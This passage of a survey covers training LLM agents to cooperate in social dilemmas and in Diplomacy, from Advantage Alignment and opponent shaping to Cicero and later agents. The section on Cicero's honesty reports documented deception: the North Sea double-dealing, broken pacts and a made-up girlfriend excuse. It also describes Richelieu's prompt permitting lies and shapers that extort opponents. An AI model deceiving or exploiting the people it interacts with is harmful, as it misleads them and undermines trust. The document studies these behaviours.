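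The fixed length of the game adds to the problem, because nobody can retaliate after the tenth round, but it does not seem to be the main cause. Piche and colleagues found no difference in practice between games of fixed and random length.

### Rewarding the total payoff

A simple remedy is to reward each copy for the sum of both payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating therefore raises the total by 1 if the other player cooperates and by 3 if the other defects. In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way averaged 49.9 points a round when playing each other, almost the maximum.

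Training on summed rewards teaches a model to keep cooperating with a player who defects. When models trained this way played models trained on their own payoffs, they averaged 17.5 and their opponents averaged 50.6. Even a cooperator that always asked for the right number of coins would average only 25 against a player who always asks for everything. Summed rewards are therefore useful only when one designer controls every player.

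### Moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b-it, a small pretrained model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral principles. Their utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. Their deontological reward, named after the branch of ethics that judges actions by rules, penalizes the model for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round.

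The deontological penalty does not apply when the other player has just defected, so a player can retaliate without being penalized. Suppose a designer adds the penalty to the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting gains at most 2 points more than cooperating in a round, so a penalty above 2 makes cooperating the better choice after the other player has cooperated. After the other player has defected, no penalty applies and defecting is better. This produces tit-for-tat without changing the learning algorithm.

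Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) questions the evidence for this transfer because the training and test games were similar and the training was long. It also criticizes the focus on the model's final action instead of its reasoning. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites evidence that moral constraints can make language models more cooperative but also easier for selfish agents to exploit, a weakness that summed rewards share.

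Another way to instil moral preferences is to calculate the right decisions in advance and train the model on them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) did this for GPT-4o, a much larger model, using supervised fine-tuning and no play between agents. One version learned the choices of a purely self-interested player, and the other learned those of *homo moralis*, a type from behavioural economics that gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. With the payoffs above and a partner who cooperates a third of the time, such a player should cooperate once this weight exceeds 40%. Its behaviour depends on this weight and on its beliefs about the partner, both of which the designer has to choose.

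### Advantage Alignment

Opponent shaping takes a different approach, keeping each player's own payoff as the reward and changing how the player learns from it. The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017 predicted the other player's next update, but its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. It replaces the advantage of player 1's reply in round $t$ with

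$$C_t = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1$$

- $A_t^1$ is player 1's own advantage in round $t$, as in ordinary training.
- $A_t^2$ is the other player's advantage in the same round.
- The sum adds up player 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones. It is positive if the game has been going well for player 1 and negative if it has been going badly.
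- $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. With $\beta = 0$, the method is ordinary GRPO.

Training reinforces player 1's replies that help the other player if the game has gone well for player 1, and replies that hurt the other player if it has gone badly. The derivation assumes that the other player chooses an action more often the more it expects to earn from it. Player 1 can therefore make an action that helped it more attractive to the other player by ensuring that the rounds after it go well for that player.

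Two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma show the effect. For simplicity, let each advantage be the payoff for the round minus a baseline of 2. The advantage is then +1 for each player under mutual cooperation, −1 for each under mutual defection, +3 for a lone defector, and −2 for a lone cooperator. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the credit for round 2 is $A_2^1 + 1.62\, A_1^1 A_2^2$.

| Round 1 | Other player in round 2 | Player 1 in round 2 | Ordinary advantage | Advantage Alignment |
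|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperates | Cooperates | +1 | 1 + 1.62 × 1 × 1 = 2.62 |
| Both cooperated | Cooperates | Defects | +3 | 3 + 1.62 × 1 × (−2) = −0.24 |
| Only the other player defected | Defects | Cooperates | −2 | −2 + 1.62 × (−2) × 3 = −11.72 |
| Only the other player defected | Defects | Defects | −1 | −1 + 1.62 × (−2) × (−1) = 2.24 |

The ordinary advantage favours defection after either move, while Advantage Alignment favours cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection, as in tit-for-tat. Advantage Alignment's extra term is zero in round 1 because there are no earlier rounds. In real training, though, the ordinary advantage in round 1 also includes rewards from later rounds, so an opening defection reduces total reward once the other copy has learned to retaliate.

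Piche and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split. At 0.5, defecting would still have the higher credit in this example after one good round (2.19, compared with 1.41 for cooperating). After two good rounds, cooperating would have the higher credit.

Larger values of $\beta$ can sustain mutual defection, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. If both players defected in round 1 and one defects again in round 2, the other gets a credit of −1 + 1.62 = 0.62 for defecting and −6.86 for cooperating. Piche and colleagues found that with too large a $\beta$, agents could increase the extra term by making their own results worse. They therefore chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greedy play.

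The method needs both players' rewards during training, but the finished model plays like any other language model, using only its own information.

### Scores with cooperators and defectors

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment from eight random seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a player who always cooperates. Against a player who always defects, they cooperated in the first round and defected afterwards. Over ten rounds against this opponent, tit-for-tat would earn an average payoff of 0.9 a round, compared with 1 for defecting from the start.

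The table shows average points per round in the other two games. Where the players differ, the first number is for the player named first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors follow fixed strategies, and the score for two cooperators follows from the game's rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are models trained on summed rewards, and the defectors are models trained on their own rewards.

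| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

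In Split No-Comm, a player facing a cooperator earns more by defecting (141.7) than by cooperating (127.5). Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a player earns more by cooperating as that agent does (109.8) than by defecting (86.5), so the method removes the incentive to defect. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate.

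In Trust-and-Split, defecting against a cooperator raises a player's payoff only from 49.9 to 50.6 points but lowers the cooperator's by more than 32. Ordinary training still led to defection, so a small private gain is enough to produce it.

The trained agents took more than an equal share from cooperators, who earned about 25 points less in Split No-Comm than they would have with each other. Agents always played partners with the same seed number, so when two Advantage Alignment agents played each other, they were copies from the same training run. It's unclear whether agents from separate runs would cooperate or misread each other's moves as defections.

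Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat was less effective. The instructions produced roughly the right behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but not robust cooperation in the other two games, where the model also has to work out what counts as a defection.

### Ablations and failed runs

In half of the training games, Piche and colleagues drew the opponent from a buffer of past versions of the agent. They tested the importance of this buffer, the group baseline and the extra term by removing each in turn. The table shows average rewards over three seeds when each agent played a copy of itself.

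| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer of past agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the extra term ($\beta = 0$) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the extra term, agents played greedily in every game and every seed, even though they still trained against a buffer of past versions, so the buffer alone does not prevent defection. Removing the buffer made agents greedy in Split No-Comm but had almost no effect in the other two games. The group baseline mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free-form messages make rewards noisy. Without it, the model barely improved on its starting point. Removing it had no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where only the players' choices are random, so all the games already form one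 group.

In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight full runs still ended in greedy play, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split scored 27.5 each, the other six must have averaged about 46 to give the overall average of 41.6. Most runs were therefore closer to full cooperation than the overall average, but a developer who trains a single agent this way has a substantial chance of getting a greedy one.

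Piche and colleagues trace the failed runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model assigned to its replies when it wrote them and the probabilities used in the update. The mismatch led to poor updates, and the model's language began to drift. The model then often broke the required format and had to retry, which left time for fewer updates.

The method also did not transfer to Olmo3 7B Instruct, a model from a different family. Piche and colleagues trained it on Trust-and-Split with the settings they chose for Qwen. In all three runs, its word choice became much more random after about 400 steps and its output became malformed. Different settings might have helped, but so far the evidence for Advantage Alignment in language models comes from one model family.

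### Steering what an opponent learns

Advantage Alignment adds opponent shaping to the update for each reply. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, instead let one agent learn over a longer period than the other. Their method, ShapeLLM, works in trials:

1. The two agents play an episode of 20 rounds, in five games at once.
2. The opponent, an ordinary learner, updates its weights to increase its own reward.
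3. They play another episode, and so on for five episodes.
4. At the end of the trial, the shaper updates its weights to increase its total reward over all five episodes.

The shaper's reward includes rounds played after the opponent has learned from earlier ones, so the shaper gains by teaching the opponent habits that benefit the shaper. Its prompt shows the last round and a count of each outcome so far in the trial. The shaper needs no access to the opponent's weights or learning algorithm. Both agents were copies of the pretrained Gemma-2-2b-it, each reply was a single token, and training changed only small adapters.

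In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earned 4 points, and the other payoffs were the same as in Piche and colleagues' version. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, earning 1.00 each. A shaper earned 3.96 a round while its opponent earned 0.10, so the opponent cooperated almost all the time while the shaper defected. Early in training, the shaper cut its own cooperation sharply. It then held its cooperation at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, before slowly reducing it further. The opponent could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested the agents as they were at the end of training, so the result doesn't show how long an opponent that kept learning would continue to cooperate.

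Giving an ordinary learner the counts of past outcomes did not improve its results in the prisoner's dilemma, so the shapers' advantage did not come from that information alone. Shapers also won nearly every round of matching pennies and got their preferred result in the game of chicken, where each player wants to go straight while the other swerves.

Shaping can also lead both players to a better outcome. In a stag hunt, 90% of the runs with two ordinary learners ended with both hunting hare. With a shaper, all runs ended with both hunting stag, and each player earned 3.96 instead of 1.30. To obtain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. All runs then reached mutual cooperation, and the opponent, which still had the ordinary payoffs, earned 2.86. When they instead rewarded the shaper for the sum of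 both payoffs, it cooperated while its opponent defected, as expected from the earlier results for summed rewards.

ShapeLLM can produce extortion or cooperation, depending on the shaper's reward. Such shaping is a particular concern for language models that keep learning from their interactions after release, because an outsider could influence their training just by playing with them. The experiments do not show how well shaping works when agents can talk freely or when the opponent is a larger model.

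### Learning to cooperate from varied partners

Shaping an opponent during its training requires one agent to update faster than the other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can lead to cooperation without this difference in update speed if agents train with a sufficiently varied set of partners. They used small recurrent networks, not pretrained language models.

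Their agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, half against another learning agent and half against simple fixed players. Each fixed player had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves alone.

Agents trained with two different algorithms learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues explain this in steps, which they tested separately:

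1. Varied partners teach an agent to identify its partner's strategy during the game and switch to the best response. The weights stay the same during a game, so this is in-context learning.
2. Such an agent is open to extortion, since a partner can behave in a way that makes cooperation the best response and then take more than an equal share. A new agent trained against a frozen one of this kind learned to do exactly that.
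3. When two extorting agents train together, each one's pressure makes the other cooperate more. Their weight updates reinforce this, and both end up cooperating.

Two ablations support this explanation. The agents ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed players, and also when they told each agent who its partner was, which removed the need to infer the partner's strategy from play. The third step was not always stable. With one of the two algorithms, some pairs went back to defection, depending on the random seed.

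Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach would suit language models, which already adapt within a conversation and train on varied data. But in the ablation by Piche and colleagues, language models trained against a mixture of past copies of themselves became greedy in every run without the extra term. The two results don't contradict each other, because past copies of one model are much less varied than random strategies, and Piche and colleagues' games lasted 10 rounds instead of 100. Training a pretrained language model against a varied set of strategies would test the idea directly.

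### Larger models and larger groups

Piche and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Garcia Segura and colleagues trained models with up to 2 billion. The argument that ordinary updates favour defection does not depend on model size, but on how strongly a model retaliates at the start. A larger model that already plays something close to tit-for-tat could remain cooperative under ordinary training, whereas one that forgives too easily would probably drift to defection.

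Models differ greatly in how much they cooperate before any training on these games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same prompt. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Anthropic's models ranged from 69% to 72%, and Google's from 8% to 57%.

Cooperation can also depend on how many past rounds a model sees. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see one past round, but in only 25.3% when it could see 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round at every history length. A model that always cooperates with its own copy may be good at reciprocating or may cooperate with anyone, and games against a copy cannot show which. The second kind would be more likely to become greedy under ordinary training.

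Ordinary post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, may already lower cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of seven families of small open models: pretrained, fine-tuned on demonstrations, and final. Copies of each model played social dilemmas with each other for 200 rounds. In one three-player game, each player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. When models could see 40 past rounds, the pretrained versions gave about 54% of the time and the final versions about 10%.

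The pretrained models' cooperation rate was close to one half and hardly changed when giving became less worthwhile, so they may have been choosing almost at random instead of cooperating. Random choice does not explain the effect of history as easily. Across six games, showing the models 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in pretrained models, 8 in fine-tuned ones and 11 in the final versions. These models were not trained on the games, so defection between agents can increase even when no developer trains for it.

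Results for two players may also overstate how well these methods work in larger groups, where retaliation is less precise. Suppose ten players can each put one point into a pool, which is then multiplied by four and shared equally. Each contribution returns 0.4 to every player, so a player gains 0.6 by withholding. If another player retaliates by withholding for a round, the defector loses only 0.4. At least two players have to retaliate to make defection unprofitable, and each of the seven bystanders then loses 0.8 as well. The bystanders may see the retaliators as defectors and start withholding too. Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment in a form that considers the results of one other player, and they did not test it with more.

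## Diplomacy after Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, players choose whom to help and whom to attack, so they can form alliances against greedy neighbours. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. The map has 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs, and any promises they make are not binding. Then they all submit secret orders for their units at the same time. To take a defended location, a unit usually needs support from a second unit, which can belong to another player.

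If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common scoring rule squares each player's number of centres and divides by the sum of the squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum, but the guarantees for self-play in zero-sum games hold only for two players. With seven, any two can gain together at the expense of the rest. Players need allies to make progress, but only one can win outright, so a player may eventually benefit from betraying an ally.

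Allies also need shared conventions. Suppose France and Germany want to take a location together. The attack succeeds only if one moves in and the other supports that move. France moving with German support and Germany moving with French support are both equilibria, like driving on the left or the right.

### Training from scratch

Researchers first worked on no-press Diplomacy, a version without messages. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, with no human games. The agent uses small specialized networks, not a language model. On each turn, training works as follows:

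1. A policy network proposes actions for every player, and the program keeps the most likely ones. An action is a full set of orders for all of a player's units.
2. A value network estimates how well each player would do after different combinations of these actions.
3. Regret matching uses these estimates to find an approximate equilibrium for this one turn.
4. The copies play that equilibrium. The policy network trains towards the equilibrium and the value network towards its expected result.

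A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions, so the policy network can easily miss a good one. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which only two actions would dislodge an important enemy unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. They therefore borrowed the idea of double oracle. Their program takes a good action, randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adds the best variation to its list of candidate actions if it improves on the current equilibrium. In two-player Diplomacy, this raised the agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 927 to 1,023.

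That two-player version, France against Austria, keeps the map and the rules but removes the alliances. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. It scored 87%, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. Its play was superhuman, although agents trained specifically to exploit it still won most of their games against it.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. Equally good and compatible agents would score one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier agent, learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human-started" agent used the same learning method as DORA but began with networks trained on human games, and kept proposing actions from the human-trained network during self-play. The scores for the single agent, in percent, were:

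| Single agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-started | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

Six DORAs easily beat any single outside agent, but one DORA among six SearchBots scored lower than a SearchBot in its place would have on average. The clearest evidence that conventions were responsible comes from cross-play between two training runs. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA again with a different random seed, then played one agent from each run against six from the other. The lone agent scored only 3.2% in one direction and 7.5% in the other. The two runs seem to have reached different, incompatible equilibria.

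Starting training from human play helped a great deal against SearchBot, which plays somewhat like a human, but the resulting agent still did very badly among DORA agents. As in the stag hunt, the equilibrium that training reached depended on where it started.

### Staying close to human play

A human-trained starting point can wear off during self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept a penalty for unusual moves throughout training. They first trained a network to imitate human games, which they call the anchor policy, $\tau$. When the program looks for an equilibrium on each turn, every player $i$ maximizes

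$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score and $\pi_{-i}$ are the other players' policies. The penalty is the same kind as GRPO's, with strength $\lambda$. The best policy under the penalty gives action $a$ a probability proportional to

$$\tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the expected score for that action. With a very large $\lambda$, the player imitates humans. With a very small one, it simply chooses whatever scores best.

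The joint attack by France and Germany shows what the penalty fixes. Suppose success is worth 0.05 to each of them. Human players in this position usually have France move and Germany support, and each takes its usual role 90% of the time. If both copies take their usual roles with probability $p$, then at equilibrium

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log 9 + \frac{0.05\,(2p-1)}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.005$, two outcomes are stable. Depending on where training starts, both players almost always take their usual roles or both almost always swap them. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty leaves only the usual roles stable. The attack then succeeds almost every time, compared with 82% of the time for two players who merely imitate humans.

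One fixed $\lambda$ describes real opponents poorly, since some play close to the best available move and others follow habit. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore drew $\lambda$ at random for each player while computing the equilibrium, from values between 0.0001 and 0.1 on most turns. The agent expected others to behave like humans of mixed ability, but it played with the smallest of these values itself, which left it almost free to choose its own best reply.

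Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High differed in the range of penalties used in training. A third agent, BRBot, was trained for comparison as a best response to the imitation network. The agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. Ranks are by Elo among the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games.

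| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The errors are too large to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, or even BRBot, but DORA was clearly weaker. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

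In games among AI agents, a retrained version of the human-started agent scored 20% against a varied population, compared with 28% and 29% for the two Diplodocus agents. Agents trained without the penalty also made less human-like moves as training went on. Diplodocus-High improved while still predicting human moves well.

The anchor stays fixed throughout training. In Leal's small zero-sum games, a fixed reference away from equilibrium left the final policy exploitable. Diplodocus is probably exploitable for the same reason, but the anchor also helps its partners understand its moves.

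### Cicero

Meta's Cicero added conversation by combining a planner of this kind with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). The language model learned to write messages by imitating the 12.9 million messages in a set of 40,408 human games, and the planner decided what its messages should be about. Self-play trained the planner's networks without any conversation, because simulating the messages would have taken too much computation, so the language model never learned from winning or losing.

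An intent, which is a set of planned actions for the speaker and the listener, connects Cicero's planner to its language model. If Cicero plans to move to Bulgaria with Italy's support, the language model writes a message asking Italy for that support. Human messages aren't labeled with intents, so Bakhtin and colleagues trained another model to infer the actions each message implied. They trained it only on conversations in which players seemed to be telling the truth, because a liar's actual orders would have given the wrong label.

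During a game, Cicero repeats these steps whenever it sends or receives a message:

1. A network trained on human games predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation. These predictions serve as the anchor policies.
2. The planner works out what each player will probably do, using the penalty for departing from the anchor. A promise of help makes help more likely in the anchor, but the planner still checks whether keeping the promise would benefit that player.
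3. Cicero chooses the action with the highest expected score against these predictions, with a small penalty for contradicting what it has said.
4. For each message, it combines its own planned action with an action for the listener. It picks the likely listener action that would help Cicero most.
5. The language model writes candidate messages, and filters remove those that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

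In one example, Cicero played France and proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, the planner estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat, and Cicero moved its own forces away. When England replied with hostility, the planner estimated about a 90% chance of an attack, and Cicero kept its defences. When England asked for a withdrawal that would have left France open to attack, Cicero pulled back its fleet but kept its armies in place.

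Conditioning Cicero's language model on intents improved its messages. Experts judged 93% of them consistent with Cicero's plan, up from 83% when the model saw only the game state and the conversation. They rated 37% as notably high in quality, up from 29%.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The opponents did not know that an AI was playing in these games until Meta told them after the research ended. Each negotiation lasted only five minutes, which may have hidden some of Cicero's mistakes.

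### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero's dialogue was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The design supports part of this claim, since Cicero's messages describe the action it plans to take when it sends them. But Cicero can change its plan after any later message. Its planner covers only the current turn, and the future actions in its intents come from a model that imitates humans, so a promise about next year does not bind the planner. The last filter blocks messages that would give away a damaging plan, so Cicero can stay silent about an attack without stating anything false.

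Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game records and found broken promises that the original paper had not reported. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth, whether or not a system has beliefs of its own. They give four main examples:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
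- Also as France, it agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

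Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. A change of plan could explain the attacks on England and Russia. Park and colleagues argue that it cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had already agreed to the invasion when it reassured England. Cicero probably wrote the girlfriend message by imitating how people explain an absence, since no planned move would require it.

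A few examples cannot settle whether Cicero was "largely" honest, because they do not show how often it deceived anyone. They do contradict a stronger claim that Park and colleagues quote from one of Cicero's makers, that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

### Strategy or persuasion?

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured these behaviours over 24 new games. Each had two to four human players, with copies of Cicero in the other seats. The humans knew they would face an AI. They wrote down their planned moves before each negotiation and marked every message they sent or received as truthful or not.

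Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. To measure broken commitments and persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a parser that turns messages into moves. They counted a commitment as broken when a player agreed to a move and then didn't order it. They counted persuasion as successful when a player ordered a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
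|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke commitments to humans about half as often as humans broke commitments to each other. Both rates are low partly because they are percentages of all messages, including those that promise nothing. The detector used to find broken commitments is also weak. Only 51% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It compares specific promised moves with the final orders, so it misses a player who agrees to an alliance and then attacks. Most of the cases that Park and colleagues found involve this kind of betrayal, so the low rate does not contradict their findings.

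The human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. But they were poor at spotting lies, correctly identifying only five in the 2,276 messages between humans. They told 273 deliberate lies to Cicero and 45 to each other.

The persuasion result is more reliable, because 81% of the persuasions the detector flagged were real. Humans and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but humans succeeded with other humans twice as often as Cicero did. Part of the gap may come from players distrusting an AI rather than from Cicero arguing less well. By the end of a game, players' guesses about who was a bot had an F-score of 0.81, where 1 means no mistakes, whereas Cicero's original opponents had no reason to look for a bot.

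Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether Cicero needs to talk to win. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, three of the seven players could send messages and the other four could not. Depending on the game, those three could hold full conversations, send only messages about moves, or send only random messages from old games. Players with the best kind of communication gained 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. Cicero's strength in these games therefore came mainly from its planner. The test involved only copies of Cicero, and talking may matter more with humans, who can refuse to work with a silent player.

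### Welfare Diplomacy

Standard Diplomacy rewards betrayal, because every gain comes at someone else's expense. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023) changes the scoring so that all seven players can do well. After each winter, a player receives welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its units. A player with five centres and two units gets three points, and disbanding both units would raise this to five. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no single winner, and each player tries to maximize its own points.

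Disarming makes a player richer but easier to attack, so the game resembles a social dilemma. Mukobi and colleagues analysed a simplified map with at least six players, who can take one neutral centre each, disarm at the end of an agreed year and jointly punish anyone who attacks. This strategy is an equilibrium for almost every choice of year, and disarming earlier is better for everyone. But if players disarm before the final year, someone could rearm and seize undefended centres, so the better equilibria require players to coordinate a punishment.

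The agents in the experiments were only prompted, with no training in the game. The models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, all since superseded. Mukobi and colleagues measured how well copies of one model did together in ten-year games, using the geometric mean of the players' average yearly points, which is zero if any player gets nothing. GPT-4 did best, and Claude 2.0 also beat a random policy, but many of the other models did not. Players captured centres from each other much more often when GPT-4 played standard Diplomacy than when it played under the new scoring.

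Mukobi and colleagues then built an exploiter from GPT-4 and an older policy trained by reinforcement learning on no-press Diplomacy:

1. It plays like the other agents until they have ten or fewer units between them, or three years have passed.
2. It switches to the trained policy and captures centres while the others are weak.
3. Once it has more than ten centres, or two years remain, it switches back to GPT-4, disarms and collects welfare points.

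A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. When there were two, they had to share the conquered centres, so the less successful one gained less. The victims failed to defend themselves, kept disarming beside aggressive neighbours, and kept attributing peaceful motives to players already attacking them. Like the cooperators trained on summed rewards, they had found a good outcome among themselves but could not enforce it. The test probably understates the danger, since Mukobi and colleagues wrote the switching rules by hand instead of training an exploiter for this game. They also ran each exploitation experiment only once per set of exploiters.

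### Later agents built on language models

Cicero relied on a large archive of human games. Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to do without one in *Richelieu* by using a general language model, such as GPT-4 or Llama 3, for both planning and conversation. In self-play, copies of the agent play all seven powers, and the program stores the positions, goals, messages and results in a memory without changing the model's weights. In later games, the agent retrieves experiences with a similar position and goal and uses them to revise its plan. The approach resembles the written advice from a critic in early bargaining experiments, but the stored experiences carry over to new games.

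Guan and colleagues report that Richelieu outperforms Cicero. They expect more self-play to help less over time, because new games add fewer new lessons and retrieving several nearly identical experiences leaves less useful information in the prompt.

Before replying to another player, the Richelieu agent considers whether that player is lying, what it really wants, whether it is an enemy and whether deceiving it is necessary. It also keeps a score of each player's honesty. Cicero's designers tried to tie its messages to its planned moves, whereas Richelieu's prompt explicitly allows the agent's messages to differ from its planned moves.

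In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model's weights, but for the no-press game. Their model chooses orders one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given. A player with ten units and 26 possible orders for each has about 10¹⁴ combinations, but the model makes only ten choices, each from 26 possible orders.

Choosing one unit at a time could lead to a poor overall plan, so the value of each order has to account for what the remaining units can do. If $a^d$ is the order for unit $d$ and $D$ is the number of units, its value is

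$$Q^d(a^{1:d}) = \log \sum_{a^{d+1:D}} \exp\left\{Q(a^{1:D}) + \beta \log \tau(a^{1:D})\right\}$$

The sum covers all possible orders for the remaining units, $Q$ is the expected reward of the complete action, $\tau$ is a human-like anchor policy and $\beta$ sets its influence. Suppose there are two units and the anchor gives every action the same probability. If the first unit attacks, the complete action is worth 1 or 0, depending on the second unit. If the first unit holds, the action is worth 0.8 either way. The sums are $e^1 + e^0 = 3.72$ for attacking and $2e^{0.8} = 4.45$ for holding, so the first unit holds 54% of the time, even though the best action starts with an attack. Xu and colleagues prove that choosing unit by unit gives the same probabilities as choosing a complete action at once.

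The training data come from games played by DipNet, an earlier network that imitates humans. A search with the human-likeness penalty estimates the value of each action, and the language model learns to imitate the actions, with more weight on the valuable ones. This fine-tunes the model towards an equilibrium computed by a separate search, rather than training it by reinforcement learning against itself.

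Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM outperformed Cicero with 1.5% of the data. The comparison covers only play without messages. No agent used search in their main tests, which removes much of what made Cicero strong, but they also compared DipLLM with a version of Cicero that used search. The 1.5% figure is estimated from GPU use and probably excludes the earlier training of DipNet and of the value function used in the search. Their proof that the method approaches an equilibrium applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Even there, the guarantee weakens as $\beta$ grows or as the anchor gives some actions lower probability.

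*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) returned to the full game with messages and made it possible to test almost any language model without fine-tuning. Its main contribution is a text description of the board clear enough for a 24-billion-parameter model to finish games reliably. Larger models played better in its experiments.

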